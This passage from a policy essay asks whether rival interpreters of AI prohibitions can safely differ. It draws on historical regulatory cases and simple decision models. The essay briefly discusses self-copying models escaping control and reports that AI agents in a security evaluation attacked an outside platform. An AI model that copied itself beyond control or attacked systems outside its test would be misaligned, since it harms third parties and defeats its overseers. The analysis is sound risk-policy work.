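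In his dissent, reproduced in LSU Law Center's *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, Justice Brandeis wrote that a "single courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens wished, and could test new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". He conceded that nobody knew whether it was wise to keep new firms out of crowded industries, but he thought the courts should let a state find out. Arkansas had already passed a similar law, and bills had appeared in Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, New York and Texas.

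The ice law easily met the condition about risk. If it failed, people in Oklahoma would pay too much for ice, and Texans could learn from the failure and drop their own bill. Brandeis also assumed that Oklahoma could repeal the law. His laboratories therefore work only if the harm from a failed experiment stays where people chose the experiment, and if those people can stop it.

The majority accepted that states could experiment but set another limit, holding that no state could give up "certain essentials of liberty" for the sake of an experiment.

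Oklahoma and Texas wrote their own laws rather than interpreting a shared text differently. The Supreme Court made the final decision on whether those laws were valid, as it may in the current dispute over state AI laws. So the laboratories argument isn't strictly an argument for interpretive pluralism. Pluralists can still use it, because one authority can learn from what another permits, whether they have different texts or read the same text differently.

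### AI prohibitions that meet the condition

A ban on social scoring probably meets both of Brandeis's conditions. If one government reads the ban narrowly and scores its residents, the harm falls on those residents, other governments can see the results, and a later government can delete the scores. A ban on AI that poses as a human nearly meets the conditions. A deceptive chatbot can reach users abroad, but its operator can switch it off.

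The harm from mass surveillance may stay inside one country, but a government that can identify every opponent may never lose power. Its people may then be unable to end the experiment.

Safety-critical prohibitions are the least suited to experiments by separate interpreters. If a government lets an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, most of the people killed by a mistaken launch will probably live in other countries. If it permits the release of a model that copies itself or helps people make a biological weapon, it also endangers countries whose governments refused to permit it. Brandeis's argument doesn't support such experiments, because he tolerated experiments on the grounds that everyone else was safe from them.

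### Wildavsky on trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, argued for taking more risks than that. He wrote it as a letter to *American Scientist* four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and attacked the idea that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. People learn mostly by finding out what went wrong, he argued, and later models of a machine are safer because engineers have corrected the faults in the first ones. A society that forbids trials until someone proves them harmless has fewer errors to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule.

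Wildavsky distinguished anticipation (preventing harm) from resilience (recovering from it). Anticipation is expensive because people can imagine far more harms than actually happen, and money spent guarding against all of them isn't available for recovering from one that nobody imagined. A uniform precaution can also be wrong everywhere at once. He preferred to "diversify rather than unify risks", and wanted the country to have several sources of energy so that no single failure could cripple it. Pluralists could likewise argue that having three different readings of a prohibition spreads the risk of a bad one instead of concentrating it in a final interpreter.

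Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. Wildavsky thought backups and competing firms divide risks this way, as long as each can fail without bringing down the others. In a review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Short considers that condition critical because complex, tightly coupled systems often don't meet it. He also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms but paid little attention to who got which. If one interpreter's experiment injures people in another's territory, those people may not care much that the interpreter learned something.

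Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but his tests for when to do so lead to different conclusions about AI. According to Short, he preferred anticipation only where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Neither is true of a model that might copy itself, so by that test interpreters should rely on resilience. Yet in his 1979 letter he recommended guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if a situation were so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. For safety-critical prohibitions, this test should take priority over the first, because resilience is useful only to people who can still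 recover.

### Containing the danger before learning

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how American regulators had handled five technological risks. They explain that trial and error can fail when an error affects the whole planet, has irreversible effects, or takes a long time to detect. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to emerge. They were still surprised by how well trial and error had worked for pesticides, where dead bees, damaged orchards and sick workers served as warnings.

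Their clearest success was the regulation of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiments and required containment for the rest, so that an organism was unlikely to escape the laboratory or establish itself outside. As experience accumulated, the agency dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment. Regulators of nuclear power started with a similar plan but tightened their rules over time. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the risks of DNA research being easier to contain and test.

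An AI developer can also test a dangerous ability behind barriers, but the barriers can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered, and in August OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published reports that other developers could learn from.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. They considered wild land that people could develop now or later. An owner who leaves it wild this year can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building. If people will know more next year about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.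 Even someone who cares only about average outcomes should count it.

Suppose an interpreter has to rule on a model that nobody can recall after its release. There are two periods, and a safe model yields a benefit of 10 in each period people can use it. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model also yields 10 if people use it in the first period, but in the second period it yields nothing and causes a loss of 120, regardless of when the developer released it. By the second period, research will have shown whether the model is dangerous.

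| Ruling | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 120 = −3 | 7 |
| Forbid for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbid now, permit later if safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

An interpreter who compares only the first two rows will permit the model, because 7 is more than 0. But waiting is worth 9. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $L$ the loss it would cause and $b$ the benefit in one period, waiting is better than permitting now whenever

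$$pL > b,$$

which in this example means any loss above 100.

Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. If research would catch only half of the dangerous models, waiting would be worth 3, and it would be better to permit the model now. Waiting is better than permitting the model now only if research would catch more than about 83% of them. If the loss were 1,000, permitting the model now would be worth −81, so refusing it would be right even if nobody learned anything more.

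Suppose A and B each govern a territory where the same numbers apply. B permits the model, and A waits to learn from the result. If any harm stays in B's territory, A learns without suffering it, and waiting is still worth 9 to A. But if a dangerous model spreads everywhere, A suffers the loss whatever it ruled, and its expected total from waiting falls to 9 − 12 = −3. If A permitted the model too, it would get 7, provided that a second release did no further damage. B's permission exposes A to the danger and removes A's reason to wait, so an interpreter that considers only its own territory may copy a permission that it thinks was a mistake.

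Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need changing when development can be partial. An owner can build on a tenth of the land and keep the rest wild. Similarly, an AI developer can offer a chatbot to a thousand users before offering it to a million. A self-copying model is harder to release in part, because one copy may make all the others.

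### Sunstein on irreversible and catastrophic harm

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into two principles for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

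The two principles apply to different harms. The extinction of a beetle species is irreversible but usually not catastrophic, while a country may recover from a catastrophic flood. The case against experimenting is strongest when a harm is both irreversible and catastrophic, as it could be if a dangerous model spread beyond anyone's control.

Sunstein thinks there are limits to what regulators should sacrifice to keep an option open. Precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid many precautions too. For example, a country that closes its nuclear plants for safety may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible. So A can't justify a ban merely by saying that the harm would be permanent. It also has to consider what losses the ban would cause and whether anyone could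 recover them later.

### Thalidomide

In October 1957, a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. West German law didn't then require a regulator to approve new drugs. Sales in Britain began in 1958, and in September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug in the United States. American law already required evidence that a drug was safe, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly replied that the evidence was incomplete.

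Kelsey didn't know at first that thalidomide caused birth defects. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's letter to the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken it for months. She asked the company for more data and asked what the drug might do to a fetus. Later that year doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the West German market in November.

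The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, partly because the American company had given tablets to doctors as a trial while it waited for approval. But most of the harm occurred in countries where companies sold the drug. Kelsey could use evidence from British patients without exposing most Americans to the same risk.

Other countries learned from West Germany's experience with thalidomide, some of them slowly. The British distributor withdrew the drug within days, but it stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until September. In October 1962 the US Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

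This was mostly a case of different rules, since West Germany and the United States had different drug laws. It is probably the best case for letting regulators differ on a dangerous product, but it also shows how much harm such learning can involve. Withdrawing the drug prevented new injuries, but nobody could undo the ones children had already suffered. Brandeis also made his laboratories conditional on citizens choosing the experiment, and the German and British patients did not know they were in one.

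| What made learning possible | Thalidomide | Self-spreading AI system | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays where the product was permitted | Largely | No | No |
| Ending the permission prevents new harm | Yes, within months | No, if copies are out of reach | No, if people are infecting one another |
| Others can learn before they are exposed | Yes | Only if they notice in time | Only if it spreads slowly |

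Data centre operators might find and delete some copies of a runaway system, and quarantines and vaccines might slow a pathogen. Some releases might therefore turn out to be recoverable, but an interpreter can't rely on that when it gives permission. Even if a developer withdraws an AI model that helps people make a pathogen, users keep what they have already learned or made.

### What interpreters can vary safely

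Interpreters can still experiment by running tests. In the early 1950s, engineers feared that boiling water would make nuclear reactors unstable. Morone and Woodhouse recount that engineers let water boil in small experimental reactors, found that the fear was mistaken, and began designing full-sized boiling-water reactors. Similarly, interpreter A could test a model without its safeguards while interpreter B tested it with them, and each could learn what the other's test had missed. The tests need their own minimum safety standard, because a badly contained test could itself cause the kind of release it was meant to prevent.

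Reporting deadlines can also vary. One regulator might require developers to report incidents within a day and another within a month, and either could change its deadline if it proved unsuitable.

Stricter readings are also fairly safe to try. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states. Some carried more than twenty times the arsenic residue considered acceptable in world trade. In the mid-1920s Britain threatened to ban American produce after arsenic on imported apples made a British family ill. Morone and Woodhouse report that shippers then limited the arsenic on exported fruit, and that fruit sold in the United States gradually improved too. If Boston or Britain had been too strict, people would have gone without some apples until officials relaxed the limit.

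Interpreters can't safely differ on whether to permit the dangerous act, and differences over the evidence they require can have the same effect. Suppose interpreter A requires a month of attacks by specialists, while interpreter B accepts 400 ordinary attempts. Under an any-permits rule, where one interpreter's approval is enough, the developer needs to satisfy only B, so B's weaker requirement becomes the standard for everyone. Interpreters can safely require different evidence if they all start from an adequate common minimum, or if A's refusal still blocks the release.

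### When a refusal is hard to reverse

B could reply that a refusal can also do permanent harm, since A's later approval cannot help someone who died waiting for a life-saving system. A refusal can also entrench whoever benefits from it. The ice law would have protected a company that had already invested $500,000, and the Supreme Court's majority complained that it would foster monopoly. A strict reading of an AI prohibition might protect the few developers that could afford to prove their systems safe. A government that banned a system for everyone except its own army would have little reason to lift the ban. Wildavsky feared that costly precautions make it harder for small organisations to compete and concentrate risk in large ones.

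The two-period example can include this danger. Waiting was worth 9 because the interpreter was certain to permit a safe model later. If there is a chance $e$ that the refusal becomes permanent, waiting is worth only $9(1-e)$. When the possible loss is 120, permitting the model now is better once $e$ exceeds about 22%, so entrenchment is a serious objection. When the possible loss is 1,000, permitting the model now is worth −81, so even a permanent refusal would be better.

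Regulators sometimes relax strict rules, as they did for recombinant DNA research when safe tests and experience gave them evidence to justify it. A refusal is therefore more likely to be reversible if research continues in the meantime. Rival interpreters can help by publishing their own evidence that a system is safe, which puts pressure on the interpreter that refused without releasing the system.

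Regular reviews would also make a mistaken refusal less likely to last. But a refusal should stay in force until the interpreter lifts it. Under the FDA's old 60-day rule, Kelsey had to keep objecting to thalidomide, and one missed deadline could have put it on the American market.

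## Do rival interpreters catch one another's errors in time?

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because she judged the evidence for herself. When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, most other countries' aviation regulators relied on the American certification, which had missed a dangerous flaw. They departed from the American regulator's judgment only after the second of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

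Three disputes over arms control treaties, on missile defences, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, offer a comparison with AI prohibitions. A rival interpreter's check is most useful if it comes before the harm and if the stricter interpreter can stop the act. The disputes also give some evidence on whether open disagreement weakens the rule, as constitutionalists fear.

### How regulators came to share an error

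Airlines can't fly a new type of airliner until regulators approve its design. The regulator in the manufacturer's country does most of this work, and others usually accept its findings after a more limited review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated that approval.

The flaw was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down when it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

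The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, later examined how this design had won approval. It found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's own staff, had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and couldn't independently assess Boeing's work on it. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development, but some certification documents still described the earlier version. The draft manual for pilots no longer mentioned MCAS, so the FAA board that dealt with training didn't fully know about it.

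EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the agency received no adequate warning that MCAS was either new or critical. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had steadily reduced the agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved. The European approval therefore added little to the American one, which relied heavily on Boeing's assessment. This is the shared error described in the earlier model, where extra permissions add little protection.

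Regulators might still have approved the aircraft if they had been more independent, because the rule was partly at fault. Boeing had applied to certify the MAX as a change to a design that dated from 1967. In such cases American rules require the regulator to assess the changed parts and whatever they affect, but not the rest of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this process, and that the process didn't adequately address how changes combine or how pilots would cope with them. A second interpreter who applied the same rule correctly could have made the same mistake.

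### Who grounded the 737 MAX first

The first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the tail surface that controls the nose moved without a command. Neither the FAA nor its Chinese and European counterparts grounded the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

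| Date in March 2019 | Regulator | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | China | Ground | Two new aircraft had crashed during take-off, with "some degree of similarity" |
| 12 | EASA | Ground | Similar causes could not be ruled out |
| 12 | FAA | Keep flying | The data showed no systemic problem |
| 13 | FAA | Ground | New evidence showed similarities between the crashes |

China's regulator gave airlines until 6 p.m. local time on the day after the crash to suspend commercial flights of the Boeing 737-8, Reuters reported in *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes* (2019). The regulator cited a policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). The European suspension took effect at 19:00 UTC on 12 March. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019) describes it as an interim step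 until more information was available.

About three hours later, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other regulator had supplied data that would justify a grounding (FAA, 2021). That was probably true, since China and EASA had not claimed to know what caused the second crash.

The next day, investigators found evidence in the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and better satellite data on its flight path arrived. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), relies on both.

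Each regulator acted under its own law. American law lets the FAA issue such an order in an "emergency related to safety in air commerce", while the European directive concerned an aircraft's continued airworthiness. But differences in wording explain little of the disagreement, because the FAA reached opposite conclusions under the same statute on consecutive days. The regulators mainly disagreed about how much proof they needed. China and EASA thought two similar crashes of a new aircraft justified stopping it, while the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. Later investigations identified MCAS as a key contributor to both crashes, so the stricter regulators were right.

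If every country had waited for the FAA, Chinese airlines would have flown the MAX for about two more days and European airlines for one. Acting separately gained little time, but rival regulators may also have made the FAA act sooner. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* notes that the American order came hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring the aircraft. The FAA attributed its decision to the new evidence alone, and no one can know how long it would have waited if no other country had barred the plane.

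Other regulators had the more important opportunity in the 132 days between the crashes, when they knew about the first crash and could have demanded their own review of the software. The joint panel's members later recommended that the FAA share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after accidents.

A strict regulator could at least stop the aircraft once it decided to. EASA also barred foreign airlines from flying the MAX into, within or out of the EU. A flight between two countries therefore needed permission from both, which amounts to an all-must-permit rule. EASA couldn't protect passengers on American domestic flights, but those flights posed no risk of a crash in Europe.

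### Europe's own review

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021. It had begun its own review when the aircraft was grounded in March 2019, and had insisted on examining safety-critical parts that it hadn't reviewed the first time, as DW reported. It audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight computers, and its pilots flew the aircraft and the simulator.

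EASA reports that this work identified a risk unrelated to MCAS. A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface without a command from the pilots. The original certification should have eliminated that risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. Simulator trials also confirmed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do at once, so the regulators and Boeing rewrote it.

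EASA was only partly responsible for making the aircraft safer. The FAA was examining the same design and announced in June 2019 that it had found another potential risk. Ky maintained that EASA had worked fully independently of Boeing and the FAA, but EASA used information from both. For one failure case, it relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

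The two regulators also ended with different conditions. EASA issued its own return-to-service directive instead of adopting the FAA's. A separate safety directive from EASA (2021) prohibited foreign operators from flying one type of precision approach with the MAX in Europe.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's primacy among regulators. Ky told the European Parliament that EASA would judge American aircraft more independently. The disagreement therefore reduced deference to one interpreter, but it doesn't seem to have weakened the requirement that aircraft be safe. If EASA keeps that promise, its approval will be better evidence of safety than it was in 2017, although manufacturers may have to wait longer for it.

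### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, so that neither could expect to strike first and then block the retaliation. Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A separate agreed statement provided that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the parties would discuss specific limits on them.

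Lasers and particle beams are based on other physical principles, and the Reagan administration wanted to investigate them for its Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced a new reading of the treaty on television. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the traditional, or narrow, reading banned developing and testing space-based systems whatever technology they used, while the broad reading allowed the parties to develop and test systems that used new technologies, provided they didn't deploy them.

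The dispute over Article V was interpretive pluralism in the strict sense. Supporters of the broad reading had a serious textual argument. They asked why the negotiators had written a separate statement about future technologies if Article V already covered them. Their opponents answered that the statement was about fixed land-based systems, which Article V didn't prohibit.

Objections came quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Soviets regarded the American programme as a future violation, many European NATO members opposed the new reading, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that this reading would gut the treaty. Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, although it considered the broad one fully justified.

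The Senate was a more lasting obstacle because the administration needed it to approve treaties and spending. Reason's *Defense*, an article critical of the treaty, acknowledges that Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, favoured the strict reading. In 1987 Nunn argued that the broad reading contradicted what officials had told the Senate when it approved the treaty. Congress then restricted spending on tests that only the broad reading would allow.

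It is hard to say how much this changed. Shultz claimed that the narrow reading already permitted every test the administration had planned, so his promise may have restricted little at first. However, the Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* complained that research had advanced faster than expected and that the narrow reading was now holding scientists back. Heritage supported the programme and had a reason to exaggerate the obstacle, but it is unlikely to have complained about a restriction that had no effect.

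In 1993 the Clinton administration reviewed the question and decided that the narrow reading was correct, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Thomas Graham, acting director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, confirmed this in a letter to Senator Claiborne Pell on 13 July, nearly eight years after McFarlane's announcement. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) lists the letter in a chronology.

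Pluralists can fairly count this as a timely check, because critics restrained the administration before it tested the systems in dispute. But the government returned to the narrow reading after a change of administration, and no rival interpreter had the authority to order that return. The Soviet Union could protest, leave the treaty or build more missiles. Congress had a more useful power because it could refuse the annual funding that tests in space need. An AI developer with private investors doesn't need a legislature to fund a release.

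The treaty survived the dispute, but arguments about its meaning continued. The Clinton administration wanted the parties to agree on a line between strategic missile defences, which the treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it didn't. Such an agreement would have let the American programme against shorter-range missiles "go forward as currently designed". In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Neither a stricter reading nor a final interpreter could have restrained a state that was free to leave.

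### How small a nuclear test does the ban cover?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It doesn't define an explosion, which matters for very small experiments. Weapons scientists can use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear test, a chain reaction does begin and releases a little nuclear energy. If the conventional explosives release more energy than the chain reaction, one could argue that no nuclear explosion has taken place.

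According to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, the negotiators rejected that reading and agreed that any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction is a violation, however small. This is the zero-yield standard. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, also treats hydronuclear tests as violations.

The treaty is not in force. Nine states whose ratification it requires haven't ratified it, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and most have observed moratoriums on testing. North Korea, which never signed, is the only state known for certain to have tested since 1998.

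For years the United States has accused Russia, with varying confidence, of breaching the zero-yield standard. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, raised doubts about Russia's compliance. When a journalist asked whether Russia was testing, he would say only that it had the "capability", according to a white paper from the Arms Control Association. Having the capability to test doesn't breach a ban on explosions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes one report in which the United States admitted not knowing how many supercritical experiments Russia had conducted in 2019, "if any", and a 2022 report in which the State Department concluded that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the standard.

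The accusations against China changed more abruptly. In August 2019 the State Department thought China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the previous year, but didn't conclude that it had violated the treaty. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes the department's April 2025 report did not mention such tests by China. Then, on 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

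*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Christopher Yeaw, a U.S. assistant secretary of state, repeated the charge against Russia and China on 17 February and acknowledged that both denied it, according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*.

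Two outside bodies looked at the evidence. The treaty's monitoring organisation had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, on the day in question. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data couldn't establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that might have come from either an explosion or an earthquake. Batool writes in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that Floyd's organisation rejected the American claim, but his statement was more cautious than that.

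DiNanno alleged that China had hidden its tests by exploding devices in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences study, which estimated that this method could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions that small near known test sites, but they can't always tell what caused the signal.

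By the test in the first section, this dispute is mostly about facts. Neither Russia nor China answered the accusations by defending a looser reading of "explosion", and complete measurements would probably settle whether a chain reaction had occurred. A final interpreter of the word would therefore help very little. Inspectors would help more, but the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* explains that short-notice inspections become available only when the treaty enters into force.

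The zero-yield standard also makes this kind of dispute more likely. A ban on explosions above 500 tons would be easier to monitor but would allow tests that help states design better weapons. The zero-yield ban forbids those tests too, but monitors can't reliably detect every breach. Drafters of AI prohibitions face a similar choice when they consider forbidding an ability that only the developer can test.

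The accusations may have weakened the rule more than any secret test did. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. Batool argues that such allegations can make a return to testing seem normal. The United States insisted on the stricter reading but had no means of stopping a suspected test, and its main threat was to resume its own tests.

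### Police use of chemicals that act on the brain

In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped in a gas to make everyone unconscious and then stormed the building. The gas killed more than 100 hostages.

The Chemical Weapons Convention didn't clearly forbid this. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". On a loose reading, riot control is only one example, so police may also use other toxic chemicals, such as anaesthetics. On a strict reading, the words "types and quantities" rule out chemicals that police can't use safely.

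The scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, supported the strict reading. Unlike tear gas, these chemicals act mainly on the central nervous system. The advisers found that the chemicals can have a very low safety margin when used as an aerosol, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently and police need it to work fast. A dose that quickly knocks out an armed man near the vent may kill a hostage beside him and may not reach another armed man across the hall.

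The convention's parties voted on the question on 1 December 2021. The resulting decision, the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), declares that aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It doesn't affect other permitted purposes, such as the use of anaesthetics in hospitals. It also calls for the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject, since the understanding depends on the current state of science.

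The U.S. State Department reported a vote of 85 to 10 and said the effort was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes. Australia, Switzerland and the United States had started the initiative, and the OPCW (2021) counted 52 co-sponsors. France's *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021) welcomed dealing with the issue within the convention.

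Russia voted against the decision. Its representative, Alexander Shulgin, argued that the decision contradicted the convention and didn't specify which chemicals it covered. According to TASS, he said there were about 10,000, many of them used in agriculture and medicine. His complaint about vagueness has some merit, because a police force might reasonably want a list. But the decision restricts only one method of use for one purpose, so it doesn't threaten farmers or pharmacists.

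The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) says the decision forbids such use in national law enforcement. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the ten opponents may not feel bound by it. International lawyers give the most weight to an interpretation that all of a treaty's parties share, but only 85 of the convention's 193 parties supported the decision. No court could order Russia to accept the majority's reading.

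The conference of the parties comes closest to being a final interpreter in these cases. It took 19 years to respond to the deaths in Moscow, and the state whose conduct had caused them rejected its decision. The vote still made the rule clearer for most governments. A police force in one of the 85 countries can no longer easily claim that the exemption covers such a gas, and a government that rejects the decision has had to say so openly. Before 2021, the text allowed both sides to claim that they were complying, so on balance the disagreement probably left the prohibition stronger.

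### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Did the check come before the harm? | Could the stricter interpreter stop the act? | Did disagreement weaken the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | No, but it may have prevented further crashes | Yes, in its own airspace | No, and EASA began to check more for itself |
| ABM Treaty | Yes, for the tests in dispute | Congress could, but the Soviet Union couldn't | It left the rule uncertain for almost eight years |
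| Nuclear test ban | Unknown | No | Probably, by giving states a reason to resume testing |
| Chemical weapons | No, it came 19 years after Moscow | No | Probably not |

The two checks that clearly restrained someone depended on control over something the other side needed. Airlines needed access to foreign airspace, and the Reagan administration needed money from Congress. The European courts in *Kadi* had a similar advantage, since the Security Council needed governments to freeze assets. Being right about the text was not enough in the other two disputes. If B permits a model's release, A's stricter reading will protect A's people only if A controls something the developer needs.

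Stopping an act early also required an interpreter willing to refuse before anyone had proved the danger. China and EASA did this after the second crash, but none of the three aviation regulators had done it after the first, although each had the legal power. A veto therefore adds little protection if its holder demands the same proof as everyone else.

Constitutionalists can't claim that one final interpreter would have done better in every case. If the FAA had had the final say, the 737 MAX would have flown everywhere until 13 March 2019. A court with authority over both superpowers might have settled the ABM dispute in 1985, but it might also have chosen the broad reading, which had respectable textual support. Pluralists who count the 737 MAX as a success still need to explain why so many regulators approved it. Dozens of national authorities gave little protection because most of them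 relied on a single authority's judgment.

Disagreement seems most likely to weaken a rule when it gives states an excuse to do the forbidden thing themselves. A state that suspects another of secret nuclear tests may want to test too, to avoid falling behind. EASA had no such motive, because grounding a dangerous aircraft gave nobody a reason to fly one. AI prohibitions could resemble either case. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building a forbidden military system might build its own, but it would have much less reason to copy a suspected breach of a ban on chatbots that pose as humans.

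### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Four cases are too few to estimate how often rival interpreters catch errors in time. Even if the cases had been drawn at random, one timely check in four (the ABM dispute) would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%.

The four cases are also not a random sample. They became famous because the disagreement was public and the stakes were high. If a second regulator quietly finds a fault and the manufacturer fixes it before the first flight, hardly anyone hears about it, so the sample leaves out many successes. It also leaves out shared errors that nobody knows about because they haven't yet caused an accident. These omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

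The count depends on judgement. One person could score the 737 MAX as a failure because of the two crashes, and another as a success because the groundings prevented a third. Nobody can score the test ban without knowing what happened at the Chinese test site in June 2020. Someone who thinks the broad reading of the ABM Treaty was correct would say that reading's critics blocked lawful research, and would count the only clear success as a restrictive error.

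A real estimate would need a list of rulings compiled without knowledge of how they turned out. For example, a researcher could take every aircraft design that EASA validated after FAA approval over ten years and count how often the European review forced a safety change before the first passenger flight. That would give a rate for aircraft, whose regulators can learn from decades of accident records. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophic releases and would have to estimate their own rate from tests.

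## Does legitimacy call for one interpreter or several?

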